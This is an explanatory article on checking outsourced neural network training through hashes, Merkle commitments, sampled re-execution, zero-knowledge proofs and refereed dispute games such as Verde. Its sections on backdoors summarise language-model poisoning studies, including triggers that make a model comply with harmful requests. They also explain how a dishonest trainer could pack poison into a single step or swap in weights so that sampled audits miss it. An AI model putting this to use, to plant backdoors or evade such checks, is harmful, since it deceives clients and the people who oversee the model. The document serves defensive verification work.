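# Verifying outsourced neural network training by re-execution: replication, refereed delegation and hardware nondeterminism

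## Outsourced training and what a client can check

Verifying outsourced training means confirming that a neural network trained by someone else is the product of the training the customer ordered. The problem arises because training takes a great deal of computing power, which many organisations rent from a service instead of buying the hardware. One way to check is to repeat all or part of the training and compare the results. The comparison is only informative if two honest runs agree, and they often do not on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used for most training.

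*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) gives the example of an education start-up that wants to adapt Llama-70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters, to teaching material it has curated. The company sends a training service its data, a specification of the model and the training procedure, and the starting weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The service returns new weights, which take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, and the company cannot tell by reading them how they were produced.

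The service could have cheated in several ways. It could have added its own examples to the data, perhaps to teach the model misinformation or to plant a backdoor, which is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. It could have trained as agreed and then edited the weights directly, or stopped after half the steps and charged for all of them. Ordinary testing may reveal the missing steps if the model is noticeably worse than it should be, but it is a poor defence against a backdoor because the company does not know which trigger to try.

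### The parties and what they may do

The company in this example is the client, which orders the training and wants assurance about the result. The service is the trainer, which the client does not trust. An auditor has enough computing power to run all or part of the training again, and could be a non-profit organisation or a competing service. A referee has little computing power and decides which of two conflicting parties is wrong. Srivastava and colleagues call the referee the judge and allow it to run about one epoch of training, meaning one pass through the data. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) requires the referee to run only a single operation from one training step, so the client can often act as its own referee.

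The usual assumption is that the trainer may do anything except break standard cryptography. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) gives a malicious trainer full control over the training script, data pipeline, memory and storage. The auditor may also be dishonest. A competitor acting as auditor has an obvious motive to raise a false alarm, so Srivastava and colleagues want the auditor to show the exact point at which the trainer went wrong, and the judge to penalise whichever side is at fault. A trainer that refuses to answer the auditor's questions in time fails the audit.

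To repeat the run, the auditor needs the data, the model architecture, the training settings and the source of randomness, and some clients and trainers will want to keep these confidential.

### A training run as a chain of states

A training run is a long computation made of many short ones with the same shape. In each training step the program takes a batch of examples and computes the model's outputs and their error (the forward pass). It then works out how a small change in each weight would change that error (the backward pass). Finally the optimizer, the rule that turns this information into new weights, makes a small adjustment. If C₀ is the starting state and Cᵢ the state after step i, the run is a chain C₀ → C₁ → … → Cₙ in which

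Cᵢ₊₁ = F(Cᵢ, Bᵢ, P, s).

Here Bᵢ is the batch, P is the code and settings such as the learning rate, and s is the random seed. The program uses the seed to derive the order of the data and any random choices inside the model. A checkpoint is a saved copy of one of these states.

The state has to include the optimizer's data as well as the weights. Adam, a widely used optimizer, keeps two running averages for every weight, so a full checkpoint is three times the size of the weights, or 96 gigabytes for a model of 8 billion parameters with each value stored in four bytes. If a check covered only the weights, a trainer could tamper with the averages, and later steps would carry the change into the model even if each step was computed correctly.

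Once the client fixes C₀, the batches, the code and the seed, every later state is determined, so cheating means departing from that sequence. If the trainer poisons an example, some step uses a batch other than the declared Bᵢ. If it edits the weights, the sequence contains a transition that F did not produce. If it stops early, it delivers some Cₘ, with m smaller than n, as Cₙ. Liu and Sharma formalize this by counting invalid transitions, the steps i at which the recorded next state differs from the declared function's output. An honest run has none, but a dishonest run may have only one, because the trainer can swap the weights at the last step.

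The chain also makes disputes tractable. If two parties start from the same C₀ and finish with different results, their computations must first differ at some step, and only that step needs to be examined.

### Hashes, commitments and Merkle trees

Comparing checkpoints directly would mean sending tens of gigabytes for every state. The parties can avoid this by comparing hashes instead. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, which is 256 bits long for the common function SHA-256. The same file always gives the same string, and nobody knows a feasible way to find two different files that share one. Hashing takes little time compared with training. Arun and colleagues needed around 15 seconds on an Apple M3 processor to hash the weights and Adam state of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. But changing one bit of a file produces an unrelated hash, so comparing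 hashes shows whether two checkpoints are identical, but not how close they are if they differ.

A hash can also serve as a commitment. A party publishes the hash now and reveals the file later, and anyone can then confirm that it is the same file. If the file is easy to guess, the party adds a random string before hashing so that others cannot test their guesses. A trainer that has to commit to all its checkpoints before the auditor chooses which to inspect cannot repair the chosen ones afterwards.

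A Merkle tree extends the idea to many items at once. Take four training examples D₁ to D₄ and a hash function H, and write ‖ for joining two strings end to end:

- h₁ = H(D₁), h₂ = H(D₂), h₃ = H(D₃), h₄ = H(D₄)
- h₁₂ = H(h₁ ‖ h₂) and h₃₄ = H(h₃ ‖ h₄)
- R = H(h₁₂ ‖ h₃₄)

The root R is the commitment to all four. After publishing R, the trainer can show that D₃ was among the examples by sending D₃, h₄ and h₁₂. The auditor computes H(D₃), appends h₄ and hashes the pair, then puts h₁₂ in front of the result and hashes again. If the final hash equals R, D₃ was in the tree, because passing off a different example would require two inputs with the same hash. The auditor never sees D₁, D₂ or D₄. Doubling the number of leaves adds one hash to the proof, so for a million examples the trainer sends about twenty hashes, or 640 bytes.

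The leaves can be anything. Srivastava and colleagues put checkpoints there, while Arun and colleagues build a tree over the individual operations of one training step. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, a manuscript of June 2026, combine three commitments into one value that the trainer publishes before the run begins:

H( H(specification) ‖ root of the dataset ‖ root of the starting weights ).

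After making the commitment, the trainer cannot change its account of what it was supposed to do, but it can still depart from that account. For example, it may commit to a clean dataset and then train on a poisoned one, and no membership proof will reveal the switch.

### What running it again tests

Re-execution addresses this by repeating the training. The auditor takes the committed inputs, applies F the declared number of times, hashes the final state and compares the result with the hash of the weights that the client received. If the two match, the delivered weights are the output of the declared program on the declared data. The method's main attraction is that the auditor does not have to know what a backdoor looks like or how to search for one. However, it cannot detect harmful examples that were in the client's own data from the start, because a perfect replay will reproduce their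 effect.

A mismatch proves that someone deviated only if honest parties always get identical bits, and with ordinary training software they do not. Different GPU types add up the same numbers in different orders, and rounding makes the total depend on the order. Srivastava and colleagues fixed the software version and random seed, turned on the available deterministic settings, and still got different results on three types of NVIDIA GPU. Any difference changes the hash, so an honest trainer would also fail this test.

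There is the expense as well. A full replay by one auditor roughly doubles the computing bill.

### Why not a cryptographic proof instead?

A zero-knowledge proof of training would, in principle, remove the need for a second run. The trainer commits to the data and the model and supplies a short proof that it trained the model on that data with the declared algorithm. The proof reveals nothing else about the data or the model, so nobody has to disclose a dataset to an auditor. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which the proof takes up 1.63 megabytes and the client verifies it in 130 milliseconds, regardless of the number of training steps.

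The trainer must express the arithmetic of each step as equations over a finite field (a finite set of numbers with exact arithmetic) and then do cryptographic work on all of them. Arun and colleagues estimate that this takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as running the program itself. Training is also a harder case than inference (using a finished model) because it runs for a long time, carries state from step to step and often involves randomness, as the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out.

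Abbaszadeh and colleagues tested their system, Kaizen, on a 10-million-parameter version of VGG-11, an image-recognition network, with batches of 16 images. The February 2024 version of their paper reported 22 minutes of proving per training step, and the July revision reported 15. Srivastava and colleagues quote the 22-minute figure. Arun and colleagues quote the 15-minute figure next to a network of 125 million parameters, but it was measured on the 10-million-parameter one. At 15 minutes a step, a run of 10,000 steps would take about 104 days to prove. Parameter count is at best a rough guide to proving time. *zkDL* (2023) had already reported less than a second per step for an eight-layer network, also with 10 million parameters, at a batch size of 64.

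The clearest progress since then is in fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small added matrices. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *zkLoRA*, prove the forward pass, backward pass and update for language models of up to 13 billion parameters. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues give the proving time as about 250 seconds per step at the largest size. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), a preprint, claims 17 to 31 seconds per LoRA step on 2,048 tokens (word fragments), depending on the size of the added matrices. If a client's own job also took 250 seconds per step, proving 1,000 steps would take about three days. That is slow, but a client with enough at stake might accept the delay. These LoRA proofs do not help a client who has ordered full training, where every weight changes.

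*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a "proof of training", but the name could mislead, because the trainer proves only the score of a committed checkpoint on test sequences that the auditor picks afterwards. The proof leaves out the backward pass and the optimizer, because Liang and colleagues consider proving every backward pass of a large language model impractical with current techniques. For the operations that the prototype covers, the proof takes 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds at 13 billion. It could expose a model that is worse than promised, but it would miss a backdoor unless the auditor happened to include the trigger in the test sequences.

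These systems also prove a slightly different computation from the one the GPU performed. Finite-field arithmetic is exact, so the usual approach first converts the model's numbers to scaled integers. The proof then covers the integer computation, while the GPU trained in floating point. In *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic*, Das, Gupta and colleagues (2026) develop proofs that an output is close to the exact one, with both sides computing only approximately. Their result is theoretical, and the paper doesn't test it on neural network training.

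Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to prove the floating-point operations themselves at the scale of the largest models. They use sampling to limit the amount of proving work. The trainer commits to intermediate results during the run, the auditor later picks a step and some random entries of its matrix products, and the trainer proves only those entries. Some of the numbers in the manuscript are measurements. Forcing deterministic operation slowed training of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on eight H100 GPUs by 1.6 percent with sequences of 2,048 tokens and by 8.2 percent with sequences of 8,192. They also timed communication between GPUs. The deterministic settings reduced bandwidth by 64 to 89 percent for one common pattern, used when several GPUs in a machine share a layer.

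The proving costs, by contrast, are calculations. The manuscript estimates that proving one full training step of a 405-billion-parameter model would take about seven hours on 1,024 GPUs, or $14,000. This estimate relies on an estimated cost per multiplication and an assumed proving speed that may be optimistic, according to the manuscript. A working proof of concept is forecast in about 36 months, depending on progress with thirteen open problems. Nobody has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass for a full language model in native floating-point arithmetic. The manuscript lists this as the riskiest of the problems.

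Sampling also weakens the guarantee. A sample of k random entries misses a change to a fraction f of a matrix with probability (1 − f)ᵏ. With the proposed k of 4,605, a change to 1 percent of the entries goes unnoticed with probability about 10⁻²⁰, but a change to one entry in ten thousand goes unnoticed about 63 percent of the time. To make up for this, the design relies on its other commitments and on devices that record the traffic between machines. The design also requires training to be exactly repeatable, because when the auditor challenges a step, the trainer reruns it on its own GPUs and must match, bit for bit, the values it committed to during training.

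## Repeating the run with other trainers or in samples

A client that cannot replay the training itself can order the same job from several trainers and compare their results. It sends each of the k trainers the same starting weights, batches, code and random seed, and each returns a hash of its final checkpoint. We assume for now that honest trainers always produce identical bits.

If two trainers return different hashes, the client knows that at least one did not run the job as specified, but not which one. A majority vote among 2f + 1 trainers gives the right result as long as at most f are dishonest, so with three trainers the client can accept a hash that two of them report. A client that only wants to avoid accepting a bad model can reject the job unless all k hashes agree. One honest trainer is then enough to protect it, because the honest hash will differ from any false one. However,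 one dishonest trainer can block every delivery. Arun and colleagues get a correct result with only one honest trainer by adding a referee that settles the disagreement.

Having k trainers each do the full run takes k times the compute of a single run. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with 1.6 billion parameters that the company Gensyn trained so that outsiders could check every step. The run took 80,957 steps and 27.8 days on 48 H100 GPUs, or about 32,000 GPU-hours. A vote among three trainers would have taken about 96,000 GPU-hours. A vote among five, which gives the right result even if two of them cheat, would have taken about 160,000.

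### When the trainers are not independent

The extra runs are worth their price only if the trainers fail independently. Suppose that each of three trainers is dishonest with probability 10 percent and that the dishonest ones deliver the same false weights. If their honesty is independent, dishonest trainers form a majority 2.8 percent of the time. If all three belong to one owner, the figure is 10 percent, the same as with a single trainer, even though the client has paid for three runs.

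A client may find it hard to tell whether its trainers are independent of one another. In *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017) design TrueBit, a market for outsourced computation that anyone can join anonymously. They assume that an attacker can create as many identities as it likes, so the accounts in a vote may not belong to independent parties. Trainers with different owners may still rent machines in the same data center, where one intruder or dishonest administrator could alter all the runs in the same way. A compromised copy of the training software would have the same effect.

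Some trainers could agree on a false result without talking to each other. If two of them stop halfway to save money, they will deliver exactly the same checkpoint, because the client's instructions determine every state up to that point.

A trainer might also skip the work and copy someone else's hash. The client can prevent simple copying by collecting from each trainer a single commitment that covers its hash, its name and a secret random string, and having trainers reveal these values only after all the commitments are in. This does not stop one trainer from privately selling its result to another.

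### Checking a random sample of steps

Re-running only part of the job is much cheaper, provided that the trainer commits to the whole run before it learns which part the auditor will inspect:

1. The trainer hashes the state after every training step and publishes the root of a Merkle tree over all the hashes.
2. The auditor draws s of the T steps at random, in a way that the trainer could not have predicted.
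3. For each step i in the sample, the trainer sends the state Cᵢ and the batch, with proofs that the hashes of Cᵢ and Cᵢ₊₁ are in the tree at the right places.
4. The auditor checks the batch against the declared data, runs the step and compares the hash of its result with the committed hash of Cᵢ₊₁.

The tree holds one hash for each state, so the state that ends one step must also begin the next. Otherwise, the trainer could train honestly up to some point, swap in different weights and train honestly from there, and every step would pass when checked individually. Because adjacent steps share a state, the swap leaves a step whose end state does not follow from its starting state. The auditor also confirms that the first state is the one the client specified and that the last contains the weights the client received.

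Suppose that m of the T steps are dishonest. A step drawn at random is honest with probability 1 − m/T, so s independent draws all miss the dishonest steps with probability (1 − m/T)ˢ. The chance of detection is therefore

1 − (1 − m/T)ˢ.

It is slightly higher if the auditor never draws the same step twice.

An auditor that re-runs 810 of Open-1B's 80,957 training steps, or 1 percent, has about a 92 percent chance of catching the trainer if 250 steps are dishonest, but only about a 1 percent chance if one step is. To have a 99 percent chance, the auditor would have to re-run about 1,490 steps if 250 are dishonest, and 99 percent of all the steps if only one is.

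Sampling single steps is also less convenient than it looks from the formula, because the auditor needs the full state from just before each one. Each Open-1B state takes up about 16 gigabytes, so storing all of them would require 1.3 petabytes. Donaghy and colleagues publish a hash for every step but save a checkpoint only every 100 steps, about 13 terabytes in total. An auditor starting from these checkpoints has to re-run whole 100-step segments, and can check eight of them for the same 1 percent of the work.

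If the 250 dishonest steps are scattered at random, they fall in about a quarter of the segments, and checking eight segments still gives a detection rate of about 92 percent. If the trainer makes the 250 steps consecutive, they fit into three or four segments and the rate drops to 3 or 4 percent. The auditor can restore the higher rate by sampling single steps, but then the trainer has to recompute the missing states. For 810 random steps, that would mean repeating more than a third of the run.

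### How few steps a backdoor needs

The number of steps a trainer has to corrupt determines whether 92 percent or 1 percent is the relevant figure. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. Each contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. The attack succeeded if the finished model produced gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without it.

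Installing the backdoor took more than 100 documents, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training tokens.

Souly and colleagues scattered the documents at random. In a run as long as Open-1B's, nearly all of them would land in different steps, and the auditor would have a 92 percent chance of noticing. But a trainer that ignores the declared order of the data could put all 250 documents into one step, since they contain only about 420,000 tokens and an Open-1B step processes 4.7 million for most of the run. The auditor would then have a 1 percent chance of noticing.

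Souly and colleagues did not test whether 250 documents in a single step would still produce the backdoor. They did vary the share of poisoned examples in each batch when they trained Pythia, a model with 6.9 billion parameters, to switch from English to German after a trigger. When that share was larger, the model needed more poisoned examples. They suspect that it needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, in which case a single step might not be enough.

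A few dishonest steps can be enough to plant a backdoor, though. When Pythia was trained on batches that consisted entirely of poisoned examples, the attack had a high success rate after four batches. That is 4,096 examples, many more than 250, but a trainer has no reason to use fewer if its risk of being caught depends on the number of dishonest steps. An auditor that re-runs 1 percent of the steps would catch four dishonest ones about 4 percent of the time. Further training on clean data weakened the backdoor only slowly, and a trainer could avoid even this by poisoning the last steps of the run.

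Fine-tuning jobs are shorter, so an auditor can check a larger share of each one. Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Placing the poison at the end of the run worked well with 100 or more poisoned examples if the learning rate stayed constant. In a run on 10,000 examples, 100 poisoned examples and an equal number of harmful requests that the model was supposed to refuse fill about seven of the 313 steps. An auditor would have to re-run a tenth of that job to have an even chance of catching them.

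Donaghy and colleagues cite the poisoning result as a reason why probabilistic checks such as proof-of-learning, which re-runs selected segments and tolerates small differences, could miss a backdoor. The number of documents alone does not establish this, because 250 documents scattered over the run would be fairly easy to catch by sampling single steps. The stronger reason is that a trainer can choose where to cheat, and can avoid using poisoned documents by swapping in backdoored weights at a single step. A client worried about sabotage should therefore plan for a single dishonest step, against which a sample offers little protection unless it covers most of the run.

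### Inspecting large training runs

Sampling is better suited to finding violations that affect a large part of a run. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposes sampling for a government that wants to check whether a company or another country is following agreed rules on large-scale training, such as a limit on total computation or a ban on certain kinds of data.

In this proposal, software built into each AI chip pauses it at random moments and records a hash of the model weights then in the chip's memory. The owner keeps a transcript of every run, containing the settings, the data in order and regular checkpoints, and gives the inspectors hashes of it. When the inspectors find a recorded hash on a chip, the owner must produce the transcript of the run that led to those weights. The inspectors then pick some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, repeat the training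 between them and accept the transcript if the results are close enough to the recorded ones. These checks run on an isolated cluster that both sides trust, so the inspectors never see the data or the weights.

The inspectors sample the chips as well, and the arithmetic is the same as for training steps. If a fraction q of the owner's chips holds evidence of a forbidden run, the number they must inspect to find at least one such chip with probability p is

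s = log(1 − p) / log(1 − q).

Shavit calculates this for an owner of 100,000 H100 chips and a run the size of PaLM, a large Google language model from 2022. Completing that run in 30 days would occupy about 990 of the chips. If each chip records a snapshot every ten days on average, 95 percent of them will have recorded at least one during the run, so q is about 0.94 percent. The inspectors then need to examine about 245 chips a month, or just under 3,000 a year, for a 90 percent chance of detection. A run 50 times as large would require about 60 inspections a year, because many more chips would hold snapshots of it.

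Shavit does not claim to have a secure way of checking the transcripts. The owner knows the true history of the run and may be willing to use more computing power to fake a transcript than it used for the training. Requiring the owner to commit to its data and settings before training would make this harder, because the owner cannot yet know which weights the chips will record. But the owner cannot commit to its data in advance for some kinds of reinforcement learning, where the model generates the data during training. Shavit's definition of security also covers only transcripts that differ substantially from the true one, and a few hundred hidden documents might not count as a substantial difference.

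### Giving the auditor a reason to keep checking

All of these detection rates hold only if the auditor actually does the checking. Checking costs money, and if trainers are nearly always honest, an auditor that approves every run without looking will nearly always be right. *Shades of Finality and Layer 2 Scaling* (2022) describes the same problem among people who check blockchain transactions. Even a cheap check costs more than assuming that somebody else has done it, a problem known as the verifier's dilemma.

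Deposits deal with the trainer's side of the problem. Suppose that a trainer can gain $10,000 by cheating and will lose a deposit D if the auditor catches it, which happens with probability d. Its expected profit from cheating is

(1 − d) × $10,000 − d × D.

Any deposit above about $870 makes cheating unprofitable if d is 92 percent, but the deposit has to exceed $990,000 if d is 1 percent. A large enough deposit can in principle make up for a low detection rate, but few trainers could afford to lock up about a hundred times what they might steal. A deposit also doesn't deter a saboteur who values the backdoor more than the money.

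The auditor's calculation is similar. If a check costs it $300 and one job in 10,000 is fraudulent, the reward for finding fraud has to exceed $3 million for checking to be profitable. Deposits that deter fraud make this worse because they leave less fraud to find. A flat fee for each check does not help, since the auditor can collect it without checking anything.

Teutsch and Reitwießner try to solve this by ensuring there are always some errors to find. In TrueBit, the party that does the computation, called the solver, prepares both a correct and an incorrect answer, and unpredictable random bits then determine which one it must publish. About once in a thousand tasks it must publish the incorrect one, and TrueBit then pays it for the wrong answer and would penalise it for the right one. Anyone who reports the planted error wins a jackpot. If each check costs $300, the jackpot would have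 to be at least $300,000 for an honest checker to break even.

The jackpots themselves give solvers a reason to cheat. Teutsch and Reitwießner give the example of a solver that deposits 10 ether, Ethereum's currency, when the expected jackpot is 1,000. It could publish a false answer, report the error under a second identity and make a net gain of 990 ether. They therefore require deposits larger than the expected jackpot for the task plus the cost of settling a dispute.

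TrueBit charges customers a tax to fund the jackpots and the cost of settling disputes. Teutsch and Reitwießner estimate this tax at 500 to 5,000 percent of the cost of the task. That would be far too expensive for a large training job, since even 500 percent would pay for five more complete runs. *A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018) proposes replacing the planted errors and jackpots with several solvers who must each submit an answer, which amounts to replication again. A client that employs a known auditor could use planted errors more cheaply, by having the trainer falsify a step in a segment assigned to the auditor and withholding the fee if the auditor doesn't report it.

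Deposits also have to deter people who only want to cause a delay. Teutsch and Reitwießner describe someone who stands to lose 1,000 ether when a computation finishes. For a deposit of 10 ether, this person could act as the solver, submit a false answer and delay the payment until the dispute ends.

Delay is also a concern for optimistic rollups, which process Ethereum transactions elsewhere and accept the results unless someone objects within a fixed period. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025) reports that the major rollups allow about seven days, because an attacker with enough control over Ethereum could block an honest challenger's messages for a while. *Looking for Attention* (2025) describes two rollup dispute protocols, BoLD and Dave, that aim to keep delays short and settlement cheap. It notes that such protocols depend on at least one honest participant who is watching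 and ready to object. Teutsch and Reitwießner consider that assumption unrealistic in a large public system where nobody is paid to watch. The assumption is more reasonable when a client has hired its own auditor.

A training contract would also need an objection period, and a week would be short for a full replay. Repeating Open-1B's 27.8 days of training in seven days would take about four times as many GPUs as the original run. The committed checkpoints make this possible because auditors can start from many of them at once and divide the segments among themselves, as Open-1B's developers invite the public to do.

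## Refereed games that settle a dispute with little computation

A majority vote fails if most of the trainers are dishonest, and a random sample can easily miss a single dishonest step. A client can avoid both problems with what cryptographers call refereed delegation, in which the trainers help locate the error. When two trainers deliver different weights, the client asks them about earlier states of the run until it finds one small operation on which they disagree, then repeats only that operation.

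Canetti, Riva and Rothblum presented the method, intended for cloud computing, in *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (2011) and in a journal article, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013). A client with a weak computer gives the same program to several servers and gets the correct answer as long as one of them is honest. The three researchers also built a prototype, Quin, for ordinary Windows programs and tested it on commercial cloud servers.

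### Finding the disputed step

Suppose that two trainers, X and Y, start from the same state C₀ and finish a run of n steps with different states. Then there must be a step where their states match just before it and differ just after it. Both trainers claim to have applied the same function F to the same state and batch at that step. F has only one correct output for those inputs, so at least one trainer got the step wrong.

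The referee finds such a step by repeatedly halving the run:

1. It starts with the interval from state 0, where the trainers' hashes match, to state n, where they differ.
2. It asks both trainers for the hash of the state in the middle.
3. If the two hashes match, the middle becomes the new start of the interval. If they differ, it becomes the new end.
4. It repeats this until the interval is a single step.
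5. It gets the state before that step from one of the trainers and checks it against the hash they agree on. It then runs the step and hashes the result, and any trainer that claimed a different hash loses.

In this example, Y cheats at step 60,000 of an 80,957-step run, the same length as Open-1B's. The table omits rounds 5 to 14.

| Round | State compared | Hashes | Steps left in the interval |
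|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40,478 | match | 40,479 |
| 2 | 60,717 | differ | 20,239 |
| 3 | 50,597 | match | 10,120 |
| 4 | 55,657 | match | 5,060 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 15 | 59,997 | match | 3 |
| 16 | 59,998 | match | 2 |
| 17 | 59,999 | match | 1 |

After 17 rounds, the referee knows that the trainers agree on state 59,999 and disagree on state 60,000. A run of this length never needs more than 17 rounds, because 17 halvings can narrow 131,072 (2¹⁷) steps down to one. Each trainer has sent 17 hashes, or 544 bytes.

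Y can also lie during the search, but this only changes which false step it will have to defend. The referee continues with the first half of the interval if Y gives a false hash for the middle state, and with the second half if Y gives the true hash. In both cases, the trainers still agree on the state at the start of the new interval and disagree on the state at its end.

In Quin's version of the game, a step is one processor instruction and the state includes everything in the computer's memory. Nehab and Teixeira (2022) restate the protocol formally in *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* and explain how the referee avoids downloading the whole state. The parties hash the memory as a Merkle tree, and one of them sends the referee only the few values that the disputed instruction reads or writes, with proofs that they belong to the agreed state. The referee's work is proportional to log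 t + log s, where t is the number of instructions and s is the size of the memory. For a program of ten billion instructions, the search for the disputed instruction takes at most 34 rounds.

The parties do more computation than the referee. A party that kept only the starting state must re-run half of the computation to answer the first question, a quarter to answer the second, and so on, which adds up to almost another full run. For Open-1B, that would mean nearly four more weeks of training.

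### Why one honest trainer is enough

If X is honest, every hash it sends is the hash of a true state, including the one both trainers agree on at the start of the disputed step. The referee therefore runs F on the true state and gets the true next state, whose hash matches X's and not Y's. The referee doesn't need to know in advance which trainer is honest, and Y's computing power makes no difference unless it is enough to break the hash function.

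With k trainers, the referee can settle disputes one at a time. An honest trainer never loses, and each dispute eliminates at least one dishonest trainer, so only the correct result is left after at most k − 1 disputes. One honest trainer out of five is therefore enough, even though the four dishonest ones could win a majority vote.

When several trainers report the same final result, Arun and colleagues merge them into one, which reduces the number of disputes, but Nehab and Teixeira show how this can fail. Suppose X and Z both report the correct final hash and Y reports a false one. If the referee lets Z answer for both, and Z is secretly working with Y, Z can give false hashes during the search and lose on purpose, so that the referee rejects the correct result. To prevent this, the client can let every trainer defend its own result, even if another trainer has reported the same one.

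Nehab and Teixeira solve the problem for large numbers of participants by requiring a stronger commitment at the start. Each party builds a Merkle tree over the hashes of all its intermediate states and publishes the root. Parties with the same root cannot give different answers later, so the referee can treat them as a team and hold a knockout tournament between teams. One honest party facing 300 opponents has to win about nine matches, whereas settling the disputes one by one could take 300. In their test, a single honest party won against 300 dishonest ones in a dispute over a program of 10.2 billion instructions, and the load on the referee was insignificant.

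The drawback is that every party has to hash its state after every step. Nehab and Teixeira reduce this work by recording only some of the states at first, then recording states at finer intervals where a dispute arises. A client that hires three or four trainers can settle their disputes separately.

### What the game takes for granted

The proof that an honest trainer always wins depends on several conditions, the most demanding of which is that honest trainers produce bitwise identical results. If two honest trainers use different GPUs and get results that differ in the last digit, the referee will find a disputed step, probably very early in the run. It will then reject any trainer whose result does not match its own calculation, possibly both. Arun and colleagues meet the identical-results condition with RepOps, a library that fixes the order of floating-point operations. *TAO* (2025)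 relaxes it by narrowing a dispute to one operator and accepting results within an error bound.

The commitments also have to be binding. Otherwise, a trainer could find two states with the same hash, agree to one during the search and hand over the other for the final check.

Deadlines are necessary because a trainer that is about to lose has no reason to keep answering. In Nehab and Teixeira's protocol, a party that misses a deadline is eliminated. The deadline has to be long enough for an honest trainer to recompute the states the referee asks about, which may take hours or days for a large model. An honest trainer that is offline for longer than the deadline will lose the dispute.

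Finally, at least one trainer has to be honest. Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2025) suggest in *Refereed Learning* that two selfish parties with opposing goals may often work just as well, since each gains by exposing the other. They don't prove this, but they point out that refereed delegation is already used where the parties have a financial incentive to tell the truth. Opposing goals are plausible if the client pays a reward to the winner of a dispute, but two trainers could still make more money by colluding.

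The protocols in *Refereed Learning* determine which of two finished models is more accurate. Two competing parties report the models' outputs and the correct answers for a set of inputs, and the client checks a single value on which the parties disagree. A client could use this to choose between two suppliers' models, but it would not learn how either supplier trained its model. The most precise version can also require exponential work from the competing parties.

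### Finding the training step in Verde

The processor version of the game is a poor fit for neural networks because a model's state takes up many gigabytes and a training step runs as highly parallel code on a GPU. If each training step were one step of the game, the referee would have to download a checkpoint and run the step itself. For a model with 8 billion parameters, it would need 96 gigabytes of memory to hold the checkpoint and more to do the calculation.

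Arun and colleagues designed Verde to avoid this. The referee finds the disputed training step in Phase 1 and the disputed operator within it in Phase 2. An operator is one node of the model's computational graph, such as a matrix multiplication. Arun and colleagues name Agatha, a 2021 protocol for disputes about inference, as the closest earlier work.

The simplest way to find the disputed training step is for both trainers to hash their state after every step and send the referee the full lists. Whether this is practical depends on how long the steps take. Arun and colleagues took about 2.5 seconds to hash the state of a Llama model with one billion parameters. An Open-1B step lasted about 30 seconds, so hashing every state was practical. For an 8-billion-parameter model, hashing takes 15 seconds, which would considerably slow a fine-tuning job with steps of a few seconds unless the hashing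 ran on separate hardware.

Verde instead uses several levels of checkpoints:

1. During training, each trainer saves N evenly spaced checkpoints. If their final results differ, both send the referee the hashes of these checkpoints.
2. The referee finds the first checkpoint on which they disagree. The disputed segment runs from the checkpoint before it to this one.
3. Both trainers re-run the disputed segment from the checkpoint they agree on, save N new checkpoints within it and send the hashes.
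4. They continue in this way until the disputed segment is a single training step.

With N = 20, the search narrows a run of 80,957 steps to a segment of about 4,048 steps, then 203, then 11, then one. The referee needs four rounds of messages, compared with 17 for halving. Teutsch and Reitwießner give the general formula, which is log t / log c rounds for a search that divides an interval of t steps into c parts each time.

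The trainers' extra work is easy to calculate. They first re-run a fraction 1/N of the job, then 1/N² of it, and so on:

1/N + 1/N² + 1/N³ + … = (1/N) / (1 − 1/N) = 1/(N − 1).

A larger N means less repeated training but more storage. The table shows the trade-off for a model of 8 billion parameters with four bytes per value.

| Checkpoints saved (N) | Training repeated in a dispute | Storage, weights only | Storage, weights and Adam state |
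|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.3% | 640 GB | 1.9 TB |
| 100 | 1.0% | 3.2 TB | 9.6 TB |

Arun and colleagues give the storage as a few hundred gigabytes for N = 20 and a few terabytes for N = 100, but they count only the weights. A trainer that uses Adam needs the full checkpoint to resume, so the relevant figures are in the last column. Every trainer has to store this much for each job until the client accepts the result, even if no dispute occurs.

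The repeated training is necessary only if there is a dispute. For a run like Open-1B's, repeating 5.3 percent of the training would take about 35 hours on the original 48 GPUs, and repeating 1 percent would take about seven hours. Several dishonest trainers could make this take longer. With N = 20, an honest trainer that has to win four disputes in a row would spend nearly six days on them.

### Finding the operator

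At the end of Phase 1, the trainers agree on the state before one training step and disagree on the state after it. The referee then examines the operations inside that step. A computational graph represents a model as a set of operators, with arrays of numbers called tensors passing between them. The client's specification usually describes only the forward pass, so Verde adds the operators of the backward pass and the optimizer update, which standard software can derive from it. The extended graph covers the whole training step, and it includes nodes that load the batch and the values from the previous checkpoint. All parties list the nodes in the same order, with each node after the ones whose results it uses.

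Both trainers run the disputed step again and make a record for each node, which contains

- the nodes that supply its inputs,
- the nodes that receive its outputs,
- the operator and its settings,
- a hash of each input tensor,
- a hash of each output tensor.

Each trainer hashes each of its records and sends the referee the list of hashes. The first position where the two lists differ identifies the disputed node, and both trainers then reveal their full record for it. The records are small because they contain only hashes of the tensors.

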